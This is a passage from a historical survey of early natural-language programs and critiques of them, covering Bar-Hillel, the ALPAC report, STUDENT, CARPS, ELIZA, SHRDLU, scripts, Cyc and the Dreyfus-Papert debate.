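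Bar-Hillel supported the sixth step with much less argument. When colleagues asked why they could not simply give the machine the knowledge, he called the idea "utterly chimerical" and said it hardly deserved discussion. His one argument was that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.

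This shows that a computer could not store every fact as a separate entry, but it does not need to. If it stores the number eight, it can compare it with any other number when the question comes up. Bar-Hillel accepted that one could imagine a machine making such inferences, but complained that nobody had seriously proposed how to make it draw them when a person would. That described the field in 1960 reasonably well, but it does not support a claim about every imaginable program. Language models' later success with Winograd's pronoun problems, which require similar knowledge, also counts against such a claim.

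A programmer could handle the toy box example by adding a table of typical sizes and a rule that an object must be smaller than whatever contains it. Bar-Hillel expected this reply and said that such a fix would fail on the next example. The size rule doesn't help with "The ink was in the pen", because ink fits into both kinds of pen and the reader has to know what a writing pen is for. His argument is strongest as a claim that translation needs a great many everyday facts, and that nobody had a method for collecting and using them. Researchers later used this lack of knowledge to explain more generally why language lagged behind games.

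Bar-Hillel was also inconsistent about how much he had proved. In the appendix, he concludes that high-quality automatic translation is out of the question "for the foreseeable future", but in the main survey he describes the same argument as almost a full demonstration that such translation is unattainable "altogether". Only the first conclusion follows from the limits of programs at the time.

### How often it mattered

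Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur. He thought they might be rare in some scientific writing and absent from whole articles. But they occurred sometimes, and the user of a translation would not know where, so he wanted researchers to give up full automation and build systems in which a human editor corrected a machine's draft.

He also warned against judging progress by the number of possibilities a program had eliminated. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations if many of its words are ambiguous. If a program leaves only four words undecided, with three options each, the number falls to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. Those four words may be the ones that need knowledge of the subject, so the program may be further from finished than it seems. He thought the last fifth of the work would take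 many times as much effort as the rest.

Bar-Hillel preferred a program that printed several translations of any word it could not resolve and left the choice to the editor. Printing only the most frequent translation was simpler, but he objected that it would produce smooth English with errors that readers could not detect.

IBM researchers later counted editors' corrections to four machine-translated articles. Ambiguous words accounted for 59 percent of the corrections in one article and 16 percent in another. These figures are only an upper limit on the share caused by Bar-Hillel's kind of problem, since a better program could have resolved many of the ambiguities from the neighbouring words.

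### What the ALPAC committee measured

The IBM count appeared in a government-sponsored review. In 1964, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The Academy published the committee's findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

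The committee printed passages from four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One list of plants began "wheat, peas, onion/bow, the pine tree", because the Russian word *luk* means both an onion and a bow for shooting arrows. The other plants in the list show that "onion" is the right meaning, so the program failed on a much easier problem than the one about the pen. Another system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets".

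John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran an experiment to measure translation quality. He took 144 sentences from a Russian book about machines and thought, and collected six translations of each, three by people and three by computers. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. No student saw more than one version of a sentence. Another eighteen raters could read scientific Russian. The undergraduates' average scores were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations.

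Carroll measured accuracy indirectly. After reading a translated sentence, the rater saw the original, or a careful English version of it, and judged how much information it added. If it added a lot, the translation had lost or changed much of the meaning. These ratings ranked the six translations in almost the same order as the ratings for intelligibility. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, so a few well-chosen examples could have made either kind of translation look better.

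The experiment also shows that judging translations took more work than judging games of checkers. Samuel's program could check automatically whether it had won, thousands of times if necessary, but Carroll needed 36 trained people, each for three 90-minute sessions, to compare six translations.

A separate study by the American Institutes for Research tested people who read whole documents translated by the Air Force's system. The table compares their results with those of people who read human translations of the same documents.

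| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited machine output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited machine output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers understood a good deal of the raw output, more than one might expect from the sample passages. Editing improved comprehension much less in the earth sciences than in physics, and the committee did not explain why.

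### What it cost

Unedited machine translation was cheap to produce. The committee put it at $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $21.60 from the Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used freelance human translators. That is a difference of $13.97, but slow reading also costs money. The committee assumed that raw output took twice as long to read and valued a reader's time at $10 an hour, which adds $0.80 per reader:

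saving per 1,000 words = $13.97 − ($0.80 × number of readers)

Raw machine output was no longer cheaper than human translation once a text had eighteen readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about nine-tenths of its translations. If each copy had one reader, raw output would have cost about $126 more per 1,000 words than human translation.

The assumption of doubled reading time came from Carroll's experiment, in which people read and rated single sentences out of context. In the study of whole documents, readers were only 21 percent slower. With that figure, the saving would disappear at somewhere between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether "21 percent slower" refers to time or speed. The committee's conclusion still holds for a document with 175 readers, but by a much smaller margin.

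Editing removed machine translation's price advantage. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for human translation by outside contractors. Its machine translations took an average of 109 days, mostly because of editing and production, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

The committee also found little need for a faster machine. About 500 translators were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no open requests for a full-time translator. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

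Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, agreed that full automation was not yet feasible but expected it to become so one day. He had written in 1964 that the field had reached "a semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating. This was close to Bar-Hillel's diagnosis, except that Bar-Hillel had claimed full automation was impossible.

### Recommendations and objections

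The committee recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it wanted agencies to judge as science and not by its use for translation. Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this. The committee also recommended funding practical help for human translators, including better dictionaries and ways to measure quality. A German armed forces agency was already using a computer to print its translators a glossary of the technical terms in each text. Translators who worked without the glossary needed 66 percent more time on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

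Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. His main objection is that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, chiefly for translation from Russian into English. Washington had plenty of Russian translators, but that is little evidence of what a company needs when it has to sell its products in many languages.

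He also objects that the committee's comparison with the 1954 demonstration made machine translation seem to have got worse, when the later systems had a harder task. The committee printed eleven of the 1954 sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that they were more readable than the output of ten years later. But the early system handled only sentences its designers had prepared for, while the later ones had to translate an article whose vocabulary nobody had added to their dictionaries in advance. Two of the four later systems were also still experimental.

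The committee also treated editing selectively. In its own trial, eight translators found editing machine output harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. But in the main text, the committee quoted at length a translator who had found the work a waste of time.

Its best-known figure, some $20 million of government spending over ten years, also needs correcting. Hutchins found that this total included conferences, the committee's own costs, linguistic research with little connection to translation and probably a lot of computer equipment. He estimates that American spending on machine translation research itself was closer to $12 or $13 million.

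According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US government funding for machine translation for about twenty years and persuaded many scientists that the idea was hopeless. Work continued in Europe and Japan, and two American projects, at Wayne State University and the University of Texas, kept going into the 1970s. Several others had ended before the report. Georgetown's project, whose later output the committee had compared unfavourably with the sentences of 1954, had received no funding since 1963.

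## Programs that read inside small worlds, 1964–1977

In 1964, the year the National Academy of Sciences set up its committee on machine translation, an MIT doctoral student named Daniel Bobrow finished a program that could read an algebra problem and print the answer, both in English. Because it accepted only one kind of text, it avoided most of the ambiguity that translation programs faced in Russian scientific writing. Harvey (1997), in *Computer Science Logo Style*, calls such a restricted setting a microworld. When every sentence concerns algebra, baseball statistics or toy blocks on a table, a programmer can give most words a single meaning and leave out metaphors and most everyday facts.

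Between 1964 and 1977, researchers wrote programs that answered questions, followed instructions and held conversations within small worlds. How closely this resembled ordinary reading depended on how well the programs worked when those worlds got larger.

### STUDENT and Tom's customers

Word problems require both reading and algebra, so they show within a single task which skill was harder to program. In *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, Bobrow (1964) explained that he chose them for his program, STUDENT, because he knew that equations were a good way to store the information, he had reliable procedures for solving them, and textbooks supplied plenty of problems.

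In one of his examples, a man named Tom runs advertisements to get customers. The number of customers is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements, and Tom runs 45 advertisements. STUDENT works out in five steps how many customers he gets.

1. Substitution. The program replaces certain phrases with standard ones. "Twice" becomes "2 times", "per cent" becomes "percent" and "square of" becomes "square".
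2. Labelling. A dictionary marks words by their function in the translation. "Times", "square", "percent" and "of" are operators, "gets" is a verb, "he" is a pronoun and "what" is a question word.
3. Splitting. Bobrow stated the problem in one long sentence beginning with "if". One rule looks for "if", some words, a comma and a question word, and cuts the sentence at the comma. Another cuts at a comma followed by "and". This leaves three simple sentences.
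4. Translation. "Is" becomes an equals sign, the operators become arithmetic, and each remaining string of words becomes the name of an unknown number.
5. Solution. A separate part of the program solves the equations and puts the result into a sentence.

If C stands for "number of customers Tom gets" and A for "number of advertisements he runs", the three sentences become

x = C

A = 45

C = 2 × (0.2 × A)²

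The question creates the extra unknown x, which marks the value the program must print. Solving for it takes three operations. Twenty percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162. STUDENT prints that the number of customers Tom gets is 162.

The translation took more care than the arithmetic. "Of" means multiplication in "20 percent of the number" but not in "the number of customers", so Bobrow had STUDENT treat it as multiplication only when a numeral came just before it. He also had to decide how much of the sentence "square" applied to. STUDENT handled operators in a fixed order, which made "square" apply to everything after it. Squaring only the 20 percent would have given a wrong answer of 3.6 customers.

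In Bobrow's wording, both mentions of the advertisements are identical. O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, a chapter from a programming textbook, has a version that first mentions "the number of advertisements he runs" and later just "the number of advertisements". Most readers would not notice the difference. But two strings of words that differed at all were two separate unknowns in STUDENT, so the program would have

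C = 2 × (0.2 × A₁)²

A₂ = 45

and no way to get from A₂ to C. Bobrow provided a rule for this situation. If the equations have no solution and an earlier phrase contains the whole of a later one, STUDENT assumes that both refer to the same thing, adds the equation A₁ = A₂ and tells the user about the assumption. Another rule matches two phrases that differ only because one has a pronoun where the other has a noun.

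This decision depends on how people shorten a phrase after they have used it in full, so skill at algebra would not help with it. Bobrow's rule is a spelling-based guess about that habit.

### Long names and short rules

Equality was the only relation STUDENT could store. "A number is multiplied by 6" does not give an equation, so the program held the expression until a later sentence gave the value of "this product". It treated a phrase without arithmetic words as a name, however much information the phrase contained. Under the basic translation rules, "the age of the child of John and Jane" was a single name, and nothing in the program connected it with a family.

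Harvey shows how little the names of objects affected STUDENT's solutions. In one problem, a radio costs $69.70, which is 15 percent less than the marked price, and the task is to find the marked price. He made up another in which a giant box of detergent weighs 69.70 ounces, 15 percent less than an enormous box. STUDENT turns both into the same equation, 69.70 = 0.85 × y, and the answer is 82 dollars or 82 ounces. A person can ignore the difference between radios and detergent when doing the sum, but the program had no information about either.

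Eugene Charniak, another MIT student, found a case where this led to a wrong answer. The original problem concerns a car that travels 15 miles on a gallon of gas. Boston and New York are 250 miles apart, and the question is how many gallons the car uses on a trip between New York and Boston. The text gives STUDENT three long names but no equation connecting them, so it looks up words such as "distance" and "gas" in a glossary of stored facts. There it finds

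distance = gas consumption × number of gallons of gas used

Each short name in this equation is part of a long name in the problem. STUDENT treats each pair as equal, divides 250 by 15 and prints 16.66 gallons. Charniak (1968) pointed out in *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems* that STUDENT would give the same answer for a trip between Paris and Peking,. The program never compared the cities. It got the original problem right because a trip between two cities usually covers the distance between them, and the problem happened to give that distance.

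The matching rules also failed to match "the volume of the pile" with "the pile's volume", though they could equate "street" with "street light".

Bobrow was open about the program's misreadings, and he listed several:

| Text | What STUDENT did |
|---|---|
| "the number of times I went to the movies" | Multiplied "number of" by "I went to the movies" |
| "2 of the boys who passed" | Multiplied 2 by "the boys who passed" |
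| "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas, and 4 pears." | Split it into "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas" and "4 pears" |

He could have fixed the example about the boys by having the program treat "of" as multiplication only after a number smaller than 1. The sentence about fruit was harder to fix because the program would have needed a much better grammar to tell a list from two statements.

STUDENT could also give a correct but useless answer. One problem was to find how many spans make a fathom, given the length of a span in inches and of a fathom in feet. Without a rule that the answer must use the unit in the question, Bobrow wrote, STUDENT would "blithely answer" that one fathom is one fathom. After he added the rule, the program retrieved the fact that a foot is 12 inches and answered 8 spans.

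### Puzzles and paraphrases

STUDENT could still beat people at some problems. Mary is 24, which is twice as old as Ann was when Mary was the age that Ann is now. How old is Ann? The difficulty for a person is to keep track of two dates at once. Bobrow wrote a special rule that replaces "was when" with "was K years ago" and starts a new sentence with "K years ago", where K is a new unknown. If M and N are Mary's and Ann's present ages, the equations are

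M = 24

M = 2 × (N − K)

M − K = N

These equations give K = 6 and N = 18. STUDENT took less than a minute, whereas a graduate student who didn't know Bobrow's rule took more than five. Bobrow noted that people who learned the rule could also set up such equations much faster. The rule turned a confusing sentence into algebra without requiring any thought about Mary or Ann, and a computer could apply it as easily as a person could.

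Bobrow acknowledged that STUDENT could not solve most ordinary textbook problems exactly as written, but he could usually find a paraphrase that it solved. This makes the program's record hard to judge, because whoever rewords a problem has to understand it first, and so does some of the reading for the program.

The user could also supply a missing fact. Given a ship with a gross weight of 20,000 tons and a net weight of 15,000 tons, STUDENT could not find the weight of the cargo, so it listed its unknowns and prompted the user for more information. The user typed that the cargo's weight is the difference between the gross and net weights, and STUDENT subtracted to get 5,000 tons.

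Bobrow claimed only a limited kind of understanding for STUDENT. By his definition, a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions from the information in them. STUDENT met this definition, but under it a program can understand a sentence about Tom's customers without any information about what a customer is. STUDENT filled nearly all the memory of the machine Bobrow used, and he thought that the same techniques on a larger computer could produce a system of practical value.

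Marvin Minsky, who had supervised the thesis, was more enthusiastic. According to O'Reilly, in 1968 he called STUDENT "an example par excellence of the power of using meaning to solve linguistic problems". This is fair only for words such as "twice" and "percent", because their mathematical meaning determined how the program divided up a sentence. In a later interview with Web of Stories, Minsky described the program as "fairly successful" at first-year high school algebra.

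### CARPS

Charniak wanted to know whether Bobrow's approach would work for harder mathematics. His program CARPS ("calculus rate problem solver") read freshman problems about how fast something changes. It differentiated and simplified expressions using existing routines by his adviser, Joel Moses, who had written the integration program SIN. Charniak wrote that CARPS would have been much harder to build without such work. Since most of the calculus was already available, he worked mostly on turning the English text into equations.

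He thought STUDENT's most serious weakness was that it turned nearly every sentence into exactly one equation. "A ship is traveling east" contains useful information but is not an equation. CARPS therefore kept a record for each object, with branches for properties such as position and velocity, and filled in that record as it read.

In his simplest example, a ship is 30 miles south of a point and travelling west at 25 miles an hour. How fast is its distance from the point increasing? CARPS splits the first sentence into three statements, about the ship's position, its direction and its speed. It combines them in one record, from which it forms an equation for the distance after t hours:

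distance = √(30² + (25t)²)

Differentiating this gives the rate of change:

rate = 625t / √(900 + 625t²)

At the start, t is 0, so the rate is 0. This is correct, because the ship is then moving at right angles to the line joining it to the point. CARPS took 41 seconds.

In another of Charniak's examples, a 20-foot ladder leans against a house. Its foot is 12 feet from the house and moving away at 2 feet per second, and the question is how fast the top is moving. Although the text does not mention a right angle, a reader pictures a vertical wall and level ground, with the ladder as the longest side of a right-angled triangle. The top is therefore 16 feet up and sliding down at 1.5 feet per second. CARPS used no diagrams, but Charniak had made "ladder" a key word linked to equations the program might need.

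This let the program use a fact that the text left out, as long as Charniak had attached the fact to the right word. He had done so for two types of problem, distance and volume. A rate problem about money or temperature would have needed new key words and new equations, even if the calculus was the same. Charniak himself wrote that the problems of getting computers to understand English in general were "at present beyond our abilities", and that limiting the topic made them simpler.

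### ELIZA

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, replied to anything people typed, but the role it played was restricted. Its best-known script, or set of instructions for replying, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly encourages patients to go on talking.

ELIZA searched each sentence for key words. Each key word had a set of patterns, and each pattern had a rule for rearranging the sentence. Charniak gives the example of a user who types "You are very helpful". The program finds the key word "you", matches the words after "you are", and puts them into a stock question, "What makes you think that I am very helpful?" The same procedure would work with any words in place of "very helpful", including nonsense. If ELIZA found no key word, it made a remark without content or returned to a key word from earlier in the conversation.

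Some users of Weizenbaum's program ELIZA believed that they were talking to a person, and others knew that they weren't but still wanted to consult it, according to *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. The program had no information about the topics of its conversations and drew no conclusions from what people told it. Weizenbaum said in talks and conversations that creating intelligence was never his goal. The column concludes that ELIZA showed how a clearly unintelligent program could pass for a person.

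The psychotherapist's role made this possible. A patient who mentions a long boat trip does not expect the therapist to supply facts about boats and assumes a vague question has a purpose. A travel agent who replied that way would soon lose the customer. Charniak credits Weizenbaum with pointing out that ELIZA worked by hiding its lack of knowledge about the real world.

Weizenbaum also wrote a script that stored facts. A user could type in formulas for the areas of a circle and a sphere, give the radius of a ball as 10 and ask for the ball's area. ELIZA first proposed treating the ball as a circle. When the user rejected that, it proposed a sphere, and when the user agreed, it calculated 1,256.6359. The arithmetic was right, but the program depended on the user to tell it that a ball is a sphere.

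Bertram Raphael's program SIR had nearly the opposite strengths. It could work out that a nostril is part of a professor by combining the statements that a nostril is part of a nose, a nose is part of a person, a teacher is a person and a professor is a teacher. But SIR accepted only strictly defined forms of sentence, so it could draw conclusions from very little besides English that the user had carefully prepared.

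### SHRDLU and the blocks world

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, described in his 1971 thesis, accepted much more varied English than SIR and could also draw conclusions. It controlled a simulated robot with one hand and an eye, in a world with a table, a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids. According to Cardiff University's *Winograd's SHRDLU*, he thought the best way to experiment with complex models of language was to write a program that could understand language in some domain.

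His sample dialogue begins with the instruction "Pick up a big red block". SHRDLU handles this in three stages but can move back and forth between them.

Parsing comes first. The grammar is itself a program that looks for the parts an English sentence can have. It finds a verb at the beginning, so the sentence is probably a command. It treats "pick" and "up" as one verb and "a big red block" as the object, with "block" as the main noun.

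The program then works out the meaning by turning the grammatical object into a description that something in the scene must fit: it is a block, it is red and it is big. The word "a" means that any block fitting the description will do, whereas "the" would require one particular block. The next instruction in the dialogue is to grasp "the pyramid". There are several pyramids, so SHRDLU replies that it doesn't understand which one the person means.

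To act on the description, SHRDLU searches its list of objects and finds a big red block with a green one on top of it. The hand can grasp a block only if its top is clear, so clearing the top becomes a new goal. To achieve it, the program finds an empty space, picks up the green block, which the person had not mentioned, and puts it down there. The hand then lifts the red block, and SHRDLU prints "OK". SHRDLU records which goal each action served, so it can later answer questions about why it moved something.

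The list of objects also helped SHRDLU resolve ambiguous grammar. In "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the pyramid may already be on the block, or the block may already be in the box. While still parsing, SHRDLU can check whether there is a blue pyramid on a block. If not, it drops that reading and tries the other. SHRDLU could therefore use the facts of the situation to choose a reading, as a person would, whereas STUDENT had used fixed rules about word order. This was progress on the kind of problem Bar-Hillel had raised with his example of the box in the pen.

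Winograd based the program on the belief that a computer must understand its subject to deal reasonably with language. SHRDLU supports this view, since many of its best answers came from its information about blocks. Its reliance on that information also made it difficult to extend. In the blocks scene, the programmer could list every object and state exactly what each action did. "Pick up" meant one movement of the hand, made once the top of the block was clear. Outside the scene, the same phrase can mean collecting a child from school, acquiring an accent or paying for dinner.

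Understanding Winograd's example of the councilmen who refuse a permit would have required facts about protest, fear and local politics. Nobody can list all of these facts the way they can list the blocks on a table, and there is no simulated town council in which to check a reading. Evidence from within the blocks world was also limited, because his long sample dialogue shows what the program could do at its best but not how often it would fail with a stranger.

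### Children's stories

Charniak tried to leave the microworld in his 1972 doctoral thesis, *Toward a Model of Children's Story Comprehension*. Stories for young children use simple words and short sentences, but a reader may still have to infer why a character says something. In one of his examples, Janet wants the paints that Jack is using. She looks at his picture and tells him that the paints make it look funny.

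Most children can answer that she hopes he will stop using the paints so that she can have them, though this isn't in the story. A reader needs to know that two people usually can't use the same paints at once, that people give up things they dislike, and that someone may criticise a thing in order to get it. These facts have little to do with grammar or word definitions and nothing to do with arithmetic.

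In Charniak's model, a topic in the story activates rules, which he called demons, about what might follow. The program then checks later sentences against these rules. If a child fetches a piggy bank, for example, one rule applies if she shakes it. The program can then connect the shaking with her need for money, though a story will seldom explain that shaking a piggy bank gets coins out. If no coins come out, the program can use another rule to infer that the bank may be empty.

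Charniak partly programmed this model, and he gave it a story's content in a formal notation so that it did not have to parse English sentences. This separated comprehension from grammar and showed how difficult comprehension was even without parsing. Piggy banks needed a set of rules about shaking, coins and what it means when nothing rattles, and birthday presents and paints needed their own sets. A longer story would also leave many rules waiting at once, most of them for events that never happened. Charniak claimed only a step towards a model in his thesis title, and he had found no natural boundary like the edge of SHRDLU's table for the facts in a children's story.

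### Scripts

Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist there, proposed organising such facts into scripts, each describing a standard sequence of everyday events. Their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* used the restaurant as its main example. The restaurant script has roles, such as customer, waiter and cook, and props, such as tables, menus and food. Its scenes are entering, ordering, eating and leaving.

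Suppose a story has three sentences. John went to a restaurant. He ordered lobster. He paid and left. A program with the restaurant script can process it as follows:

1. The restaurant in the first sentence activates the script, and John fills the role of customer.
2. The second sentence matches the ordering scene, so lobster fills the place for food.
3. The third matches the end of the script. The program assumes that the standard events in between also took place, including the cooking, serving and eating.

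Schank's group at Yale wrote SAM ("script applier mechanism"), a program that answered questions about short stories. When asked what John ate in one story, it could answer "lobster", though the story never mentioned him eating. One script supplied a whole chain of events, so SAM needed far fewer separate inferences than a collection of loose rules would.

Schank and Abelson offered scripts as a theory of how people store knowledge and understand stories, which was a larger claim than Bobrow had made for his substitutions. People plausibly do have expectations about restaurants, and the theory explains why writers can leave so much out. But a program that correctly fills the gaps in a story is weak evidence that people use the same method, especially when its developers wrote the script and chose the story.

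The method also depended on picking the right script. A restaurant may appear in a story about a burglary, a kitchen fire or a man who has gone there to repair the oven, and applying the standard sequence would produce wrong answers about who ate what. If the waiter brings a burnt lobster and John walks out, the program needs a separate path for customers who leave without eating. Programmers could add one, but they had to think of it beforehand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole approach partly for this dependence on facts written out in advance.

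Schank and Abelson accepted that scripts cover only familiar situations. In one of their examples, a man who knows that his wife's operation will be expensive thinks of his Uncle Harry and reaches for the phone book. Readers understand at once that he means to ask for money, although few of them have a script for paying for an operation this way. Schank and Abelson therefore added plans and goals, which describe what people want and how they usually try to get it. A program using these could connect the operation with the phone call, provided that its programmers had supplied the facts that operations cost money, that relatives sometimes lend it, and that people use phone books to look up numbers they don't know.

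## Explanations of the gap, 1965–1995

Programs like Schank and Abelson's could use only the everyday facts that someone had written down, and nobody knew how many such facts an ordinary reader uses. Some researchers thought the programs' lack of everyday knowledge was the main reason they played checkers so much better than they read. Others blamed the programs' reliance on rules, the ambiguity of sentences, the evolution of the human brain or the small computers of the time. Each explanation led to different advice about what to build next, and a team in Texas followed one piece of that advice for four decades.

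### Missing knowledge

Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that a translation program would need an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. But much of what readers know is too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the examples that people eat only while they are awake, that you can normally see another person's nose but not their heart, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump, while half a table is not a table.

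The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that programs could not read because they lacked millions of everyday facts. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "roof" replaces "head", they take it to mean the barn's. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers can work out what "its" refers to only because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs.

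Translation raises the same difficulty. In another of Lenat's examples, Mary pours water into a teakettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so the translator has to work out that the water has become hot, even though the sentence doesn't mention heat or a stove.

This explanation fits the contrast with games well, because Samuel never had to tell his program what a piece is made of or why people play. But it does not explain why programmers could not simply type the facts in. Lenat decided to test whether they could.

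### Cyc

Lenat and Mary Shepherd started the Cyc project in 1984. They planned to write roughly a million everyday facts by hand, in a logical notation that a program could reason with. Lenat expected these to be enough for Cyc to start gathering more knowledge in the mid-1990s by reading and learning. He later wrote that they had known success was unlikely but saw no alternative. Because he had predicted how many facts Cyc would need and when it would start learning, the project was an unusually direct test of the missing-knowledge explanation.

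To find the facts, the team read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to settle an ambiguity. They then made each fact as general as they could. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" became a rule that different physical objects don't share physical parts. They could not generalize the second rule much further, because different objects often share an owner or a country of origin.

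General rules saved the Cyc team a lot of typing. They would have needed about a hundred million rules to state separately, for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, that one is not the other (that a moose is not a mouse, for example). Instead they gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups share no members unless one is part of the other.

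Almost every everyday fact has exceptions. For example, people can see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except in total darkness or during surgery. The team therefore treated most facts as true by default and attached each one to the contexts in which it held.

Lenat and Marcus show how the program could use such facts to answer a question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The argument runs as follows:

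1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the girl.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that the girl has walked.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

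Each step is simple, but the conclusion is only likely. If an argument used six independent facts that each held 95 percent of the time, all six would hold about 74 percent of the time. Cyc could produce arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were 99 percent reliable, all hundred would hold about 37 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of reasoning can go wrong in this way.

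By 1995 the team had put about 100 person-years into Cyc and entered roughly a million facts and rules, using about 100,000 basic concepts. By 2023, after 2,000 person-years, Cyc had tens of millions of facts and rules.

The project reached its target size, but Cyc did not learn to read on its own. In 2023, almost thirty years after the date Lenat had set, he and Marcus still described people checking each new entry by hand and classed understanding natural language as an "AI-hard problem". Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies from questions that doctors typed in English. That work needed new medical information and a new interface for the questions, so Cyc's general knowledge was not enough even for one hospital. In *Cyc*,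 an obituary for the project, Liu puts its cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

Speed was another problem. A general theorem prover could in principle have drawn any conclusion that followed from Cyc's facts, but it was so slow that the team built special procedures for common kinds of question, such as one that applies the quadratic formula. Cyc had 20 of these procedures by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team kept the general prover as a last resort until Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time. They then switched it off, which sometimes made Cyc slightly faster.

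Supporters and critics have drawn different lessons from this. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argues that machines still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it, regardless of how Cyc turned out. Stephen Wolfram calls the project "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need to go beyond logic alone. The two views are compatible. Cyc's failure to start reading is strong evidence that a million hand-written facts were not enough, and the million failed queries show that a program can have a fact and still not find it in time. But neither result casts doubt on the example of the horse and the barn, in which a reader needs to know which of them has a roof.

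### Tacit skill

Hubert Dreyfus rejected the idea behind Cyc almost twenty years before the project began. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation hired him as a philosophical consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's research, and he reported that their work was completely on the wrong track as an account of human intelligence.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". His clearest example was translation, which had the earliest success and the most expensive research but was, he wrote, "the most unequivocal failure". He also pointed out that the most impressive programs did not work as people do. Wang's program had proved all 52 theorems without heuristics, and Samuel's checkers program searched a tree of moves without imitating a human player.

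Dreyfus thought that people process information in three ways that such programs left out:

- Fringe consciousness is a background awareness of a whole situation. A chess player senses that one corner of the board looks promising before considering any particular move there.
- Telling the essential from the accidental means seeing which features of a problem matter, where a program would try one feature after another.
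- Ambiguity tolerance means understanding a remark well enough for the purpose at hand, without listing everything it could mean.

He concluded that digital computers could perform only those intelligent activities that do not need these abilities. He expanded the argument in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, and in a 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, which also criticized Cyc.

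Dreyfus also argued that every rule needs a judgement about when it applies, and that people do not make this judgement by consulting further rules. Suppose a programmer tries to replace skill with rules, and writes one saying that a guest who remarks "It's cold in here" wants the window closed. The rule is wrong if the guest is admiring a wine cellar, so the programmer adds a rule for recognising cellars. That rule fails if the guest is shivering in the cellar and wants to leave. Samuel's experience supports Dreyfus to some extent, since the checkers masters Samuel consulted could not put their knowledge into words.

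The gap between games and language follows from this view, since games have complete rules and conversation does not. But Dreyfus classed checkers as a game computers could manage and chess as one they could not, a division that later caused him trouble. He reported that a chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

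Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, replied at length and with great hostility in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He noted with some pleasure that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus. That game disproved the claim that chess programs could not reach amateur level, but it had no direct bearing on whether a program could follow a conversation.

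Papert's more important objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, and assumed that it had to check the items one by one. For a list of a million items, that takes half a million checks on average. If the list is in alphabetical order, the computer can look at the middle item, discard the half that cannot contain the target and repeat, which takes about 20 checks.

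Papert also objected to arguments based on how thinking feels. A chess player may experience a sudden sense of the whole board, but an engineer cannot learn from this how a machine must work to find the same move. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 supports his objection, because it relied on a search far larger than any person could carry out.

These replies show that Dreyfus had not proved anything impossible for computers. They do less to explain the gap, because Papert offered no example of a program that read as well as Samuel's program played checkers. Dreyfus may be right about human skill, even though his conclusion about computers doesn't follow from it.

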